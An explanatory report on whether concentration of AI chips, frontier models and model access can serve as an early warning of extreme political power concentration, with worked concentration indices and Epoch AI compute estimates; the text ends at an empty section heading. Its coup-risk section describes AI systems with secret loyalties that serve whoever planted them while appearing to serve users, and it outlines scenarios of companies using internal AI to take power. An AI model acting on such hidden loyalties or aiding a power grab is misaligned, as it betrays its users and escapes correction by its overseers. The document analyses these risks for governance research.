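# Concentration of frontier AI compute, capability and model access as a political warning sign

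## Why might concentrated AI be a political warning sign?

A few companies, almost all of them American or Chinese, own most of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, build the strongest AI models and decide who may use them. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance think capable AI could allow a very small group to take or keep political power without the many willing helpers that rulers have needed until now. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered…* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shares this worry, although he is among the people who might end up with that power. Some researchers hope that figures on who holds the chips and the models would give early warning, but it is less clear whether they can.

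### Compute, models and access

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that applies them to the user's input. During a training run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the weights until the model does well at its tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. A short answer takes a little inference, while an AI agent that works by itself on a piece of software for a day takes a lot. Both training and inference use compute, which is computing capacity supplied mainly by specialised chips in large data centres.

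Compute still matters after training. An organisation can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow, so its compute sets the size of its AI workforce. More compute can also improve each copy's work. James Tillman of Forethought explains in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that early reasoning models stopped improving once they used more compute on a task than they had used per task in training, while some recent models keep improving well past that point. Tillman believes that developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. If this ability spreads, a group that can put a thousand times more compute into a problem could get very different results from another group using the same model.

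A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that builds such models. Many developers rent some or all of their chips over the internet, which is called cloud computing. They often rent from hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle). So one company may own a chip while another decides what it computes, and the government of the country where the chip is located may have a say over both.

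Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can refuse a customer or cut one off. If a developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone with enough chips can run it without permission. Before any release, only the developer's own staff have the model. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that companies already use some models they have not released to the public.

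### From control of AI to political power

The argument starts from the fact that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, notes that people who wanted to seize or entrench power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Even coups by small forces relied on cooperation in the cases that 80,000 Hours cites, where a few battalions took power by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

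Rulers and companies need people for peaceful purposes too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Leaders have to convince a workforce of that size that its work is at least acceptable. Governments also depend on taxing what their people earn. Healthy and contented citizens work better, pay more tax and rebel less, so even a selfish government has reason to look after them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) goes further and argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they could not function without human participation.

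Capable AI could take over the jobs in which people's refusal to cooperate used to constrain those in power: soldiering, policing, administration, surveillance, and keeping computer systems running. That would be enough for the political argument, even if AI could not do all human work. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) applies the point to the American presidency, whose earlier expansions of power still ran into human limitations that AI removes.

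The balance between rulers and ruled might survive if everyone had an equally good AI workforce. The argument is that they will not, because AI helps most those who have the best systems and the chips to run many copies of them. Inside those organisations, AI may also replace employees, which leaves fewer people whose consent the leaders need. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, adds a reason why the gap between organisations could open quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months will contain much more progress. If research runs at ten times its old speed, a three-month lead is worth thirty months of progress at the old rate. In Cotra's scenario, the leading company's AI becomes so much stronger that police and armed forces can defend themselves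 only with that same company's AI.

If political power comes to depend on AI, a change in who holds the chips, the models and the permission to use them could be visible before parliaments, courts or elections look any different. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview that extreme concentration could come about without a coup or any dramatic end of democracy. In one scenario from the interview, Americans go on voting, the candidate with the most attractive handouts wins, and people accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group settles foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe, so an observer watching only for a coup or a cancelled election would miss the concentration of power.

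This chain can break in several places. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants its models to think of themselves as some of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. If that training works and survives attempts by insiders to undo it, models could refuse as people can, which would preserve the old check on power. 80,000 Hours also notes that commercial competition might keep giving ordinary people better models, or that the feedback loop in AI research might weaken and let the laggards catch up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either,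 since it is unclear whether anyone can monitor its use.

The claim that control of AI inputs will shift before institutions change is a conjecture, and it may be wrong for some of the most important cases. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own state. A head of government already has political power and might gain control of the AI afterwards. The first signs could then be familiar ones, such as a defied court ruling or a purge of senior officers, and control of the chips might shift late or never.

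### Three risk factors for a coup

The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how a small group might use AI to seize a state. It names three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalties and exclusive access. Data on concentration are much more useful for assessing some of these factors than others.

Singular loyalty means that AI systems in an army, a ministry or a company openly obey the person at the top instead of the law or the institution's rules. An example would be military systems that answer personally to a head of state. Evidence would be in design documents, procurement contracts and the rules on which orders a system must refuse. Chip ownership has little bearing on singular loyalty, because a government with fifty competing AI suppliers could demand the same obedience from all of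 them.

Secret loyalties are hidden instructions or dispositions that make an AI system advance the interests of whoever planted them while it appears to serve its users. 80,000 Hours describes how such systems could pass their loyalties on to the models they help build, until some of those models work in the armed forces. Finding secret loyalties takes technical audits of the models and good security inside the developer. Concentration matters here only indirectly, because if one company's AI is far better than anyone else's and few outsiders can use it, few people are in a position to catch a hidden loyalty.

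Concentration data could help most with exclusive access, where a handful of people have AI that is better than humans at things like strategy, persuasion and weapons development, and nobody else has anything comparable. Cotra describes a company that keeps its most advanced AI internal, sells it to no one, including the government, and uses it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. Milder forms already exist. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* applies the idea to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations in 2026 because of the harm it could do if misused. The restriction reduces misuse, but it also leaves a few private actors to decide who gets a strategically important technology and who can prepare against it. The same decision can be both a sensible precaution and a small step towards exclusive access, and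 the number of organisations with access doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Extreme power concentration and market power

Coups are only one route to extreme concentration of power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, gives the most usable definition of the outcome as a whole. Following the sociologist Max Weber, the paper defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. It defines extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes structurally entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. That power may be economic, political or military, or power over what people know and believe.

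The definition has three components, and all of them have to be present:

- AI enables an actor to acquire power. Uneven access to models can do this, and so can uneven access to hardware, of which three companies control over two-thirds worldwide by the figure that Stead and Hobbs give. An actor may also combine AI with an advantage it already has, as a government might with its security services.
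- The actor uses the power to disempower most people, for instance by capturing regulators, by repression and mass surveillance, or by dictating terms to governments and industries that cannot do without its AI.
- The disempowerment becomes entrenched. A head of state with loyal AI may no longer need generals and intelligence chiefs, who in the past could mount a challenge, and a company head may no longer need senior executives. People whose labour nobody needs lose their bargaining power. Rivals may be too far behind to mount a challenge from outside.

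Measures of concentration mostly provide evidence about the acquisition of power. They also provide some evidence of entrenchment if a lead persists and grows, but almost no evidence about whether anyone is using the power against the majority.

Market power, the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals, is narrower than political power. A firm can have a great deal of market power and still lose in court, pay its taxes and have no say over who wins an election. Dangerous political power can also exist without market power. A developer that keeps its best model in-house has no sales of that model, so an authority that measures market shares would record nothing. A government could also gain such power by commandeering a developer's servers, without having any customers.

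Competition authorities therefore ask a different question about some of the same facts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, observes that rivals have repeatedly contested the lead in model capabilities, but sees the strong concentration of compute, data and skills as a persistent risk to competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority dealt with models in its main 2023 review and considered compute only as a barrier to entry. Yet *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, finds that concentration rises upstream, towards the hardware.

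Economic and political power reinforce each other, and the same study draws on two classic accounts of how. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can steer its trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence for political ends. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm with market power can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to want it, so each kind of concentration strengthens the other. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, fears that the hyperscalers could bring back the tainted democracy of America's Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of railway fortunes. In that scenario companies gain political influence through money, which an oil company could do just as well. The danger deserves attention, but it is separate from the danger of AI replacing soldiers or officials, and a concentration figure does not distinguish between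 the two.

### What a warning sign has to do

Central bankers have worked on a similar problem for longer. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, judges indicators by how useful they are for policymakers' decisions, not just by how well they fit past crises. A signal has to come early enough for countermeasures to work, and it has to be stable, because a regulator cannot act on one that switches on and off every quarter. The evaluation also has to consider both the harm of acting unnecessarily and the harm of missing a crisis.

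A useful warning sign for AI and political power must change before the harm occurs. This requirement is stricter than in banking because economies recover from banking crises, while extreme power concentration is by definition irreversible. Outsiders must also be able to observe the sign. Compute meets this requirement fairly well. *Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier work that calls compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that people can find it, deny it to someone and count it. The capability of an unreleased model is much harder to observe.

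The sign must also distinguish danger from normal business, which is where concentration is weakest. Concentration can rise because chip plants and training runs are expensive, because a firm has made a better product, or because the industry is doing badly. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash like those of the railway age. An index of concentration would then jump while investment in AI was falling.

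Banking researchers can test a possible warning sign against many past crises and count the false alarms. There has been no case of extreme AI-driven power concentration, so researchers can't test warning signs for it this way, and any claim about what level of AI concentration is dangerous has to rest on argument.

Four quantities come closest to meeting the demands, and they belong to different steps of the argument.

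- Compute ownership is the share of the world's AI chips that each company or country holds. It indicates how large an AI workforce the owner could run, provided that the owner also decides what the chips do.
- Training is a matter of how many organisations can carry out a training run at the frontier. If only one or two could, everyone else would depend on their models or make do with weaker ones.
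- The capability lead is the distance between the best developer and a given rival, in months or in measured performance. On Cotra's argument the two units could come apart just when it matters, with a steady lead in months concealing a growing lead in performance.
- Access covers who may use the strongest models, on what terms and how soon. The access lag, the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and its availability to a given outside group, comes nearest to measuring exclusive access directly. Cotra proposes to abolish that lag by law: companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and a third party would check that they did.

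## How do concentration indices work, and what do they say about AI?

Data on compute, models and users usually come as a list of holders and amounts, and it is hard to tell by eye whether this year's list is more concentrated than last year's. Economists reduce such a list to a single number, most often the concentration ratio or the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Both use shares, so analysts must first decide what to count, who counts as one holder and what total to divide by. For AI, these choices affect the result far more than the choice of formula does.

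### From shares to a score

The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest holders. CR4 covers the four largest, and CR3 the three largest. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the combined share is divided among them. CR4 is 90% whether four companies hold 22.5% each or one holds 87% and three others hold 1% each.

The HHI separates these cases by squaring every percentage share before adding:

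HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The terms s₁, s₂ and so on are the holders' percentage shares, and N is the number of holders. A single holder scores 100², or 10,000, and N equal holders score 10,000/N. Ignoring the small companies that hold the last tenth, the even market above scores 2,025 and the lopsided one scores 7,572. Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, the same year as his account of trade dependence discussed earlier. Orris Herfindahl used it in a 1950 dissertation on the steel industry.

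An HHI of 2,025 is hard for most people to interpret, so economists often convert the score to an effective number of holders by dividing 10,000 by it. The result is the number of holders with equal shares that would produce the same score. An HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal holders, and an HHI of 5,000 to two.

The index can also be read as a probability. If the world's chips have an HHI of 2,500, two chips picked at random have a 25% chance of belonging to the same owner. In *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* (1973), the political scientists Ray and Singer noted that the index is arithmetically the same as a 1950s measure of linguistic diversity, which gives the chance that two people picked at random from a population belong to the same language group.

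The HHI squares each share, so a holder with 1% adds one point and a holder with 30% adds 900. Overlooking dozens of tiny holders therefore causes almost no error, provided that the total is right. A wrong total causes a much larger error. If the true total is twice the estimate, every share and the concentration ratio fall by half, and the HHI falls to a quarter of its estimated value.

### The American merger thresholds

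Most writers who call an AI market "highly concentrated" take the label from American merger policy. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* applies it to any market with an HHI above 1,800. The authorities presume that a merger will substantially lessen competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption with evidence. When companies with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, the difference between (a + b)² and a² + b².

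The threshold was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when the authorities raised it to 2,500 and the required increase to 200. In December 2023 they went back to the older figures. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, the presumption now covers a merger that reduces seven companies of roughly equal size to six. Seven equal companies score 1,429, and a merger between two of them raises the score to 1,837, which would not have triggered the presumption under the 2010 rule.

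The 2023 thresholds are still in force. The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026), a lawyers' guide from July, reports that the second Trump administration kept the guidelines for the sake of stability, though the authorities have not ruled out revising them. The Department of Justice's *2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023) are non-binding, so they describe how officials assess a deal but do not themselves make anything illegal.

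The 1,800 threshold applies to mergers between companies that sell in the same market. A company that grows large on its own never triggers it, and it does not measure political power. When the authorities restored the old thresholds, they cited experience and evidence since 2010 but gave no figures in their explanation. For AI, the threshold is mainly useful as a common reference point, and analysts need to check which version an author means.

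### Five developers and two totals

This example shows how much developers' shares of compute depend on the total used to calculate them. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers were using at the end of December 2025, whether owned or rented. It gives the amounts in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit speed. For each developer, Epoch AI publishes a median and a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The shares in the last two columns are calculated from the medians.

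| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| All five | 6.127 | | 100% | 38.3% |

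If the five developers are treated as the whole market, their squared shares are about 809, 668, 377, 264 and 101, which add up to an HHI of about 2,220. That is equivalent to 4.5 equal developers, and is highly concentrated by the American threshold. CR4 is 90%.

That result means less than it seems to, because any list of five developers scores at least 2,000, even if they are all equal, so the score was bound to exceed 1,800. The uncertainty ranges can't change this. The most uneven combination of values within them gives about 2,810 and the most even about 2,060, equivalent to 3.6 and 4.9 equal developers respectively. Adding developers to the list makes more difference. A sixth with one million H100e would lower the score to about 1,840, and a seventh of the same size would lower it to about 1,560, below the 1,800 threshold. This could matter in practice, because Epoch does not know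 how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models and thinks it could be a lot.

The other obvious total is all the AI compute in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. Measured against that total, the five developers contribute only about 325 points to the HHI, and CR4 falls from 90% to 34%. Their compute is the same, but they now look like the larger players in a rather fragmented field.

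The 16 million figure depends on an assumed delay between a chip's sale and its use. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by then, and Epoch assumes that chips take three months to go into service. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, the five contribute about 580 points and CR4 is 46%. If every chip sold was already running, the five contribute about 210 points and CR4 is 28%.

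The uncertainty about each developer also matters more here than it did among the five alone. With a total of 16 million, the five contribute about 155 points if every estimate is at the bottom of its range and about 680 if every one is at the top, and CR4 ranges from 23% to 51%. Even with all five at the top and only 12 million H100e running, they contribute about 1,210 points. These extremes are unlikely because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction.

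The 325 is only part of the HHI for the world's compute, because it leaves out the squared shares of whoever uses the other 62%. Nobody has published a full list of those users, but if none of them uses more than OpenAI, the complete index cannot exceed about 970. It would therefore be low however the remaining compute is divided among them.

The total used to calculate shares can also change how significant a single event looks. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI merged, the HHI among the five developers would rise by about 390 points from a level already above 1,800, which is enough to trigger the American presumption that a merger harms competition. If shares were calculated from the world's compute instead, the HHI would rise by 57 points.

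The right total for calculating shares depends on the danger in question. If the fear is that one developer will pull away from all its rivals, it makes sense to count only organisations that could plausibly keep up. The world total is better for judging whether the rest of society will have too little compute to compete or defend itself, though it probably overstates how much the rest of society could use for this. Much of that compute is used to recommend posts and adverts, generate images or run weaker models, and its owners would have to decide to use it differently. The owners are also a much smaller group than the users. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

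The HHI is also limited as a warning sign because it reacts slowly to growth from a small share. In a deliberately naive projection by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster each year than the total. They have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they are equal in size throughout, they add 200 points to the HHI at the start, 800 at the midpoint and 3,200 at the end. Their combined share would show the trend from the first year, but their contribution to the HHI would pass 1,800 only after almost four years, when they already had 60% of the compute between them.

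The HHI also doesn't show who the holders are. Epoch's ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. The HHI would be the same if the two swapped places, but the swap might matter a great deal politically, depending on each company's leaders and its relations with its government.

### Why the published indices disagree

Published HHI scores for AI range from about 490 to the maximum of 10,000. Most come from *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of supply-chain chokepoints, which scores each layer of the industry. The main outside comparison is *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of what companies charge for running language models. Its index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026.

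| What the index measures | Period | HHI | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on one routing platform, by provider | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud services, by company | 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Market for running language models, by company | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 5 |
| Frontier models released, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 2 |

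These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The score of 490 is based on a count of releases, so a developer's minor variant counts as much as a rival's strongest model. The sample includes 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, far more than the few that might give someone a decisive advantage. The count shows that many organisations can produce good models, but it provides little evidence about whether any of them can match the best.

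The figure of 1,149 measures actual use, but only on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to models from many companies. The largest provider there had 19% in July 2026. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity and American developers for 33%. The data leave out anyone who uses the ChatGPT app or buys directly from OpenAI, which has around a billion users according to Epoch. OpenRouter's customers want to switch easily between models, which is probably why no company dominates. A count of downloads would leave out closed models, because nobody can download them.

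The cloud score of 1,410 is based on cloud revenue. The study calls it a proxy because Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn much of that revenue from ordinary storage and computing, while the chips that Google and Meta use for themselves bring in none. When a source reports small suppliers only as a group, the study counts them in the market total but leaves their squared shares out of its indices, so its scores are lower bounds.

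Grouping the same model releases by country instead of by developer raises the index about tenfold, because nearly all the developers are Chinese or American. The country index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released up to July, and the study calls it provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce exactly that score, and moving one model from the leading country to the runner-up would lower it to about 5,200. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index a little above 4,000. That is still very high, but the increase since then depends on a few releases.

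Du's index moves the other way, falling from 4,558 to 2,086, mostly because OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34%. OpenAI's squared share contributed about 4,225 points at the start and 1,156 at the end, while the points from all other firms nearly tripled. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went from nothing to 13% of the market within 18 months. CR4 fell only from about 95% to 81%, which suggests that the market went from one dominant firm to a handful of large ones and that small firms gained less.

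Du describes the market as having become "moderately concentrated", but that uses the 2010 threshold for high concentration, 2,500. Under the threshold of 1,800 in force since 2023, a score of 2,086 still indicates a highly concentrated market. There is also some doubt about what the shares measure, because the three datasets Du assembles record models' prices and characteristics, not sales. The direction of change is therefore probably more reliable than the exact score.

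*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) studies the links between organisations instead of their sizes. The researchers started with 36 model providers and ran automated searches for each month since November 2022. A language model then extracted who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom from the news articles, press releases and company blogs. By October 2026 the map drew on over 13,000 documents and included about 9,700 organisations. The researchers use it to find the most central organisations and the points on which many others depend.

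The map shows a different kind of concentration, because it records which relationships exist but not how much compute or money passes through them. A small pilot project and a contract for gigawatts of capacity can each appear as a link. Cen and colleagues note that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is best around the large model providers where the search began. A company that announces every partnership will also tend to look more central than one that doesn't publicize them.

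Still, the links matter, and the HHI leaves them out. *Structural Concentration in Weighted Networks* (Riso and Zoia, 2026) makes this objection in general terms and proposes indices that combine each holder's size with its position in a network. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e. If nothing else had changed since December 2025, counting those chips as Anthropic's instead of SpaceXAI's would raise the five-developer HHI from 2,220 to about 2,360. The deal makes Anthropic stronger in one way, as the increase suggests, but on the same figures Anthropic would also depend on a competitor for about a fifth of its compute, which a list of shares doesn't show. Indices that follow control through chains of owners address a related problem.

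### Higher scores further up the supply chain

The highest scores are in markets supplied by companies and countries that mostly do not build AI models. Three firms have 74% of the market for chip-design software, which has an HHI of 2,030. The fast memory that sits beside an AI processor comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and that market scores 4,174. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, so packaging scores 8,100. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so lithography scores the maximum of 10,000.

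For minerals, the study treats each country as one holder. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt (a score of 6,241), processes about 90% of its rare earths (8,100) and produces 99% of its primary gallium, a metal used in chips (9,804). Geology explains little of this, because every mineral with reported reserves is less concentrated in the ground than in refining, and gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, which many countries have. Other countries could build refineries, but that takes time and public money.

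Upstream concentration gives a different sort of power from ownership of chips. The study explains this with a standard result about costs. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Suppose that gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only about 0.1%. A monopolist therefore cannot do much harm to chip buyers by charging more, but it can stop production by refusing to sell. China partly withheld gallium by requiring export licences in 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

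The ability to deny others an input can be politically important, and competition authorities can rarely do anything about it when the supplier is a foreign company or a state. ASML's monopoly lets ASML, and any government that can tell it whom to supply, prevent others from getting an AI workforce, but it doesn't give ASML one. An index already at its maximum is also a poor warning sign, because it can't rise any further as the political situation gets worse. Upstream scores are better for identifying who could interrupt the growth of AI than for showing that someone is about to use AI to take power.

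### Concentration without market power

*Artificial Intelligence* reviews economists' reasons for caution about concentration indices before presenting its scores. In 2019 Steven Berry and co-authors warned against reviving a discredited method that inferred market power directly from an industry's structure. Carl Shapiro pointed out that concentration also rises when efficient firms win customers, so the cause matters, and one can judge it only by looking at the particular market. Chad Syverson added that even direct estimates of market power depend on strong assumptions about costs.

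Concentration indices also depend on how the market's boundaries are drawn. One study in the review found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. This can happen when a national chain opens a branch in a town that had only one shop, which raises the chain's national share but gives the town's residents more choice. The opposite is conceivable with AI. A worldwide index could fall as more countries build data centres, while in each country one company or ministry controls all the compute its citizens depend on.

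According to the study, the boundary problem does not affect its own layers because each is a single step for which users have few or no substitutes. This is convincing for lithography and gallium, but much less so for model usage or cloud services, where customers can often switch and the OpenRouter figures show them doing so.

Du's price data illustrate how an index for a whole market can miss market power in one part of it. In the third quarter of 2024, the overall HHI was falling steadily, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost $15 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That was about 83 times the price of other models, which cost about 18 cents. A few months later, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for 55 cents. Du concludes that the $15 price reflected market power and not cost, because no firm could profitably sell at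 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive.

That inference assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit and that its model was comparable. Du's own figures also complicate it, because by the second quarter of 2025 reasoning models again cost 23 times as much as others. Still, for a short time very few companies could sell a valuable new ability, and an index of the whole market did not show this. The same could happen with a politically important ability, such as finding weaknesses in other people's computer systems.

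### An index designed for states

Political scientists were working on how to measure concentration decades before it became a concern about AI companies. Ray and Singer wanted to compare how unequally power was distributed among the major states at different times between 1816 and 1965, when the number of such states varied between five and eight. They considered using the HHI but decided that it was suitable for industries and not for states.

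Ray and Singer's objection concerns newcomers. A state might hold 90% of the military aircraft in a region of three states, then build or buy enough to keep that share when two more states join. An economist who saw this in an industry would say that concentration had fallen a little, because two more firms had managed to enter. Ray and Singer thought that among states it had risen, because a fifth of the members now held what a third had held before. They also disliked that the HHI's minimum depends on the number of members (2,000 for five, 1,250 for eight), which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

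Their alternative, which they called CON, divides the standard deviation of the shares by the largest standard deviation possible with that number of members. With the shares written as fractions, this comes to

CON = √[(Σs² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

Ray and Singer's concentration index is 0 when all members have equal shares and 1 when one member has everything. For the five AI developers, the sum of squared shares (Σs²) is 0.2219 and 1/N is 0.2. Dividing the difference, 0.0219, by 1 − 1/N, or 0.8, gives 0.0274, and the square root of that is about 0.17. Ray and Singer interpret a score of 0.33 as a third of the concentration possible in the system, so by their interpretation the developers have about a sixth.

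The same shares therefore produce a "highly concentrated" HHI but a CON much closer to equality. The HHI was high mainly because the list had only five developers. CON removes that effect and measures only the inequality among them, which was modest at the end of 2025. This inequality is also the part of the HHI that Epoch's uncertainty affects most. CON could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.32 across the published ranges.

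CON depends heavily on how many very small actors are counted, which would matter a good deal for AI. Taagepera and Ray (1977), in *A Generalized Index of Concentration*, ask whether Austria between 1939 and 1944 was a state with no power or not a state at all, and whether a count of car makers should include workshops that build five cars a year. They left the problem unsolved. Adding fifteen developers with almost no compute to the five in the example raises CON from 0.17 to about 0.43, while the HHI hardly changes. There are hundreds of small AI developers, so an analyst could get almost any CON score in that range by choosing how many of them to include.

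In another of their examples, one country completely dominates each of two isolated continents. When the continents make contact and become a single system, the index drops markedly, although each dominant country still controls its neighbours. If each continent had five countries and the two dominant ones were equally strong, CON would fall from 1 to about 0.67. Worldwide figures on AI combine American and Chinese developers in much the same way. Rivalry between the two may limit what either country can do abroad, but it does not necessarily protect an American from an American company or a Chinese citizen from the Chinese state.

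Ray and Singer's shares of power combined military personnel and spending, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and population. AI indices usually measure only one thing, such as chips, releases or revenue, and nobody has established how much political power any of these brings.

The forecasting model International Futures (IFs) still calculates the CON index for the great powers, as a more systematic alternative to labels like "bipolar" and "multipolar". It is unclear whether the index works as a warning sign, even with a century and a half of wars to test it on. Singer and two colleagues proposed in 1972 that the concentration of power among the major states affects how often they go to war. *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Ray and Bentley, 2010) describes almost four decades of research on the idea and mentions a book that calls CON the most potent single predictor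 of conflict between states. Ray helped design the index, but he and Bentley still use their subtitle to ask whether there is a connection.

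## Who owns the world's AI chips, and who uses them?

Nobody publishes a register of the world's AI chips, so every figure for a company's share of compute is an estimate. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate trackers for chip sales, chip owners, chip users and large data centres. A company's share can look very different depending on whether the tracker counts chips owned or chips used. At the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and OpenAI owned almost none, yet OpenAI may have been using more of it than Google's own AI laboratory.

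### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases its estimates of ownership on sales, because chip makers disclose more than their customers do. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, reports its data-centre revenue every quarter. Epoch AI combines that revenue with reported prices to estimate how many chips of each type Nvidia sold, then converts those counts to H100e using each chip's peak 8-bit speed.

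The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Analysts' estimates put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. About 88% of that revenue came from data-centre products, and Microsoft presumably bought nothing else, so its share of data-centre revenue was about 21%. Hyperscalers also pay perhaps 5–10% less than other buyers, so they get more chips for the same money. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, they receive

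(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips per dollar as the average price suggests. With h at one half, this adds between 3% and 6% to their chip counts.

Nvidia has said several times that its largest customers together account for around half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI adjusts its estimates of each company's share to fit. Epoch AI also checks these estimates against the companies' capital spending. Meta's share of Nvidia's sales was about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's fast-growing capital budget than the year before, which is hard to believe during an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

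The allocation is simpler for other chip makers. Google gets all the TPUs, the AI chips it designs, Amazon gets all its Trainium chips, and Chinese customers get all of Huawei's. The rule for TPUs will soon stop working, because Broadcom, which supplies them, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. According to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's summary of its hardware research, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

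Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range, draws random values from the ranges many times, and reports the median result with a 90% interval. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is clear which company owns more, because some errors, such as an error in the total number of Nvidia chips, would raise or lower both companies' figures together.

Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Trainium. In March 2026, Epoch cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking account of volumes that Amazon had disclosed (Epoch AI, sales data *Changelog*, 2026). A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so the correction removed roughly 700,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

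### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

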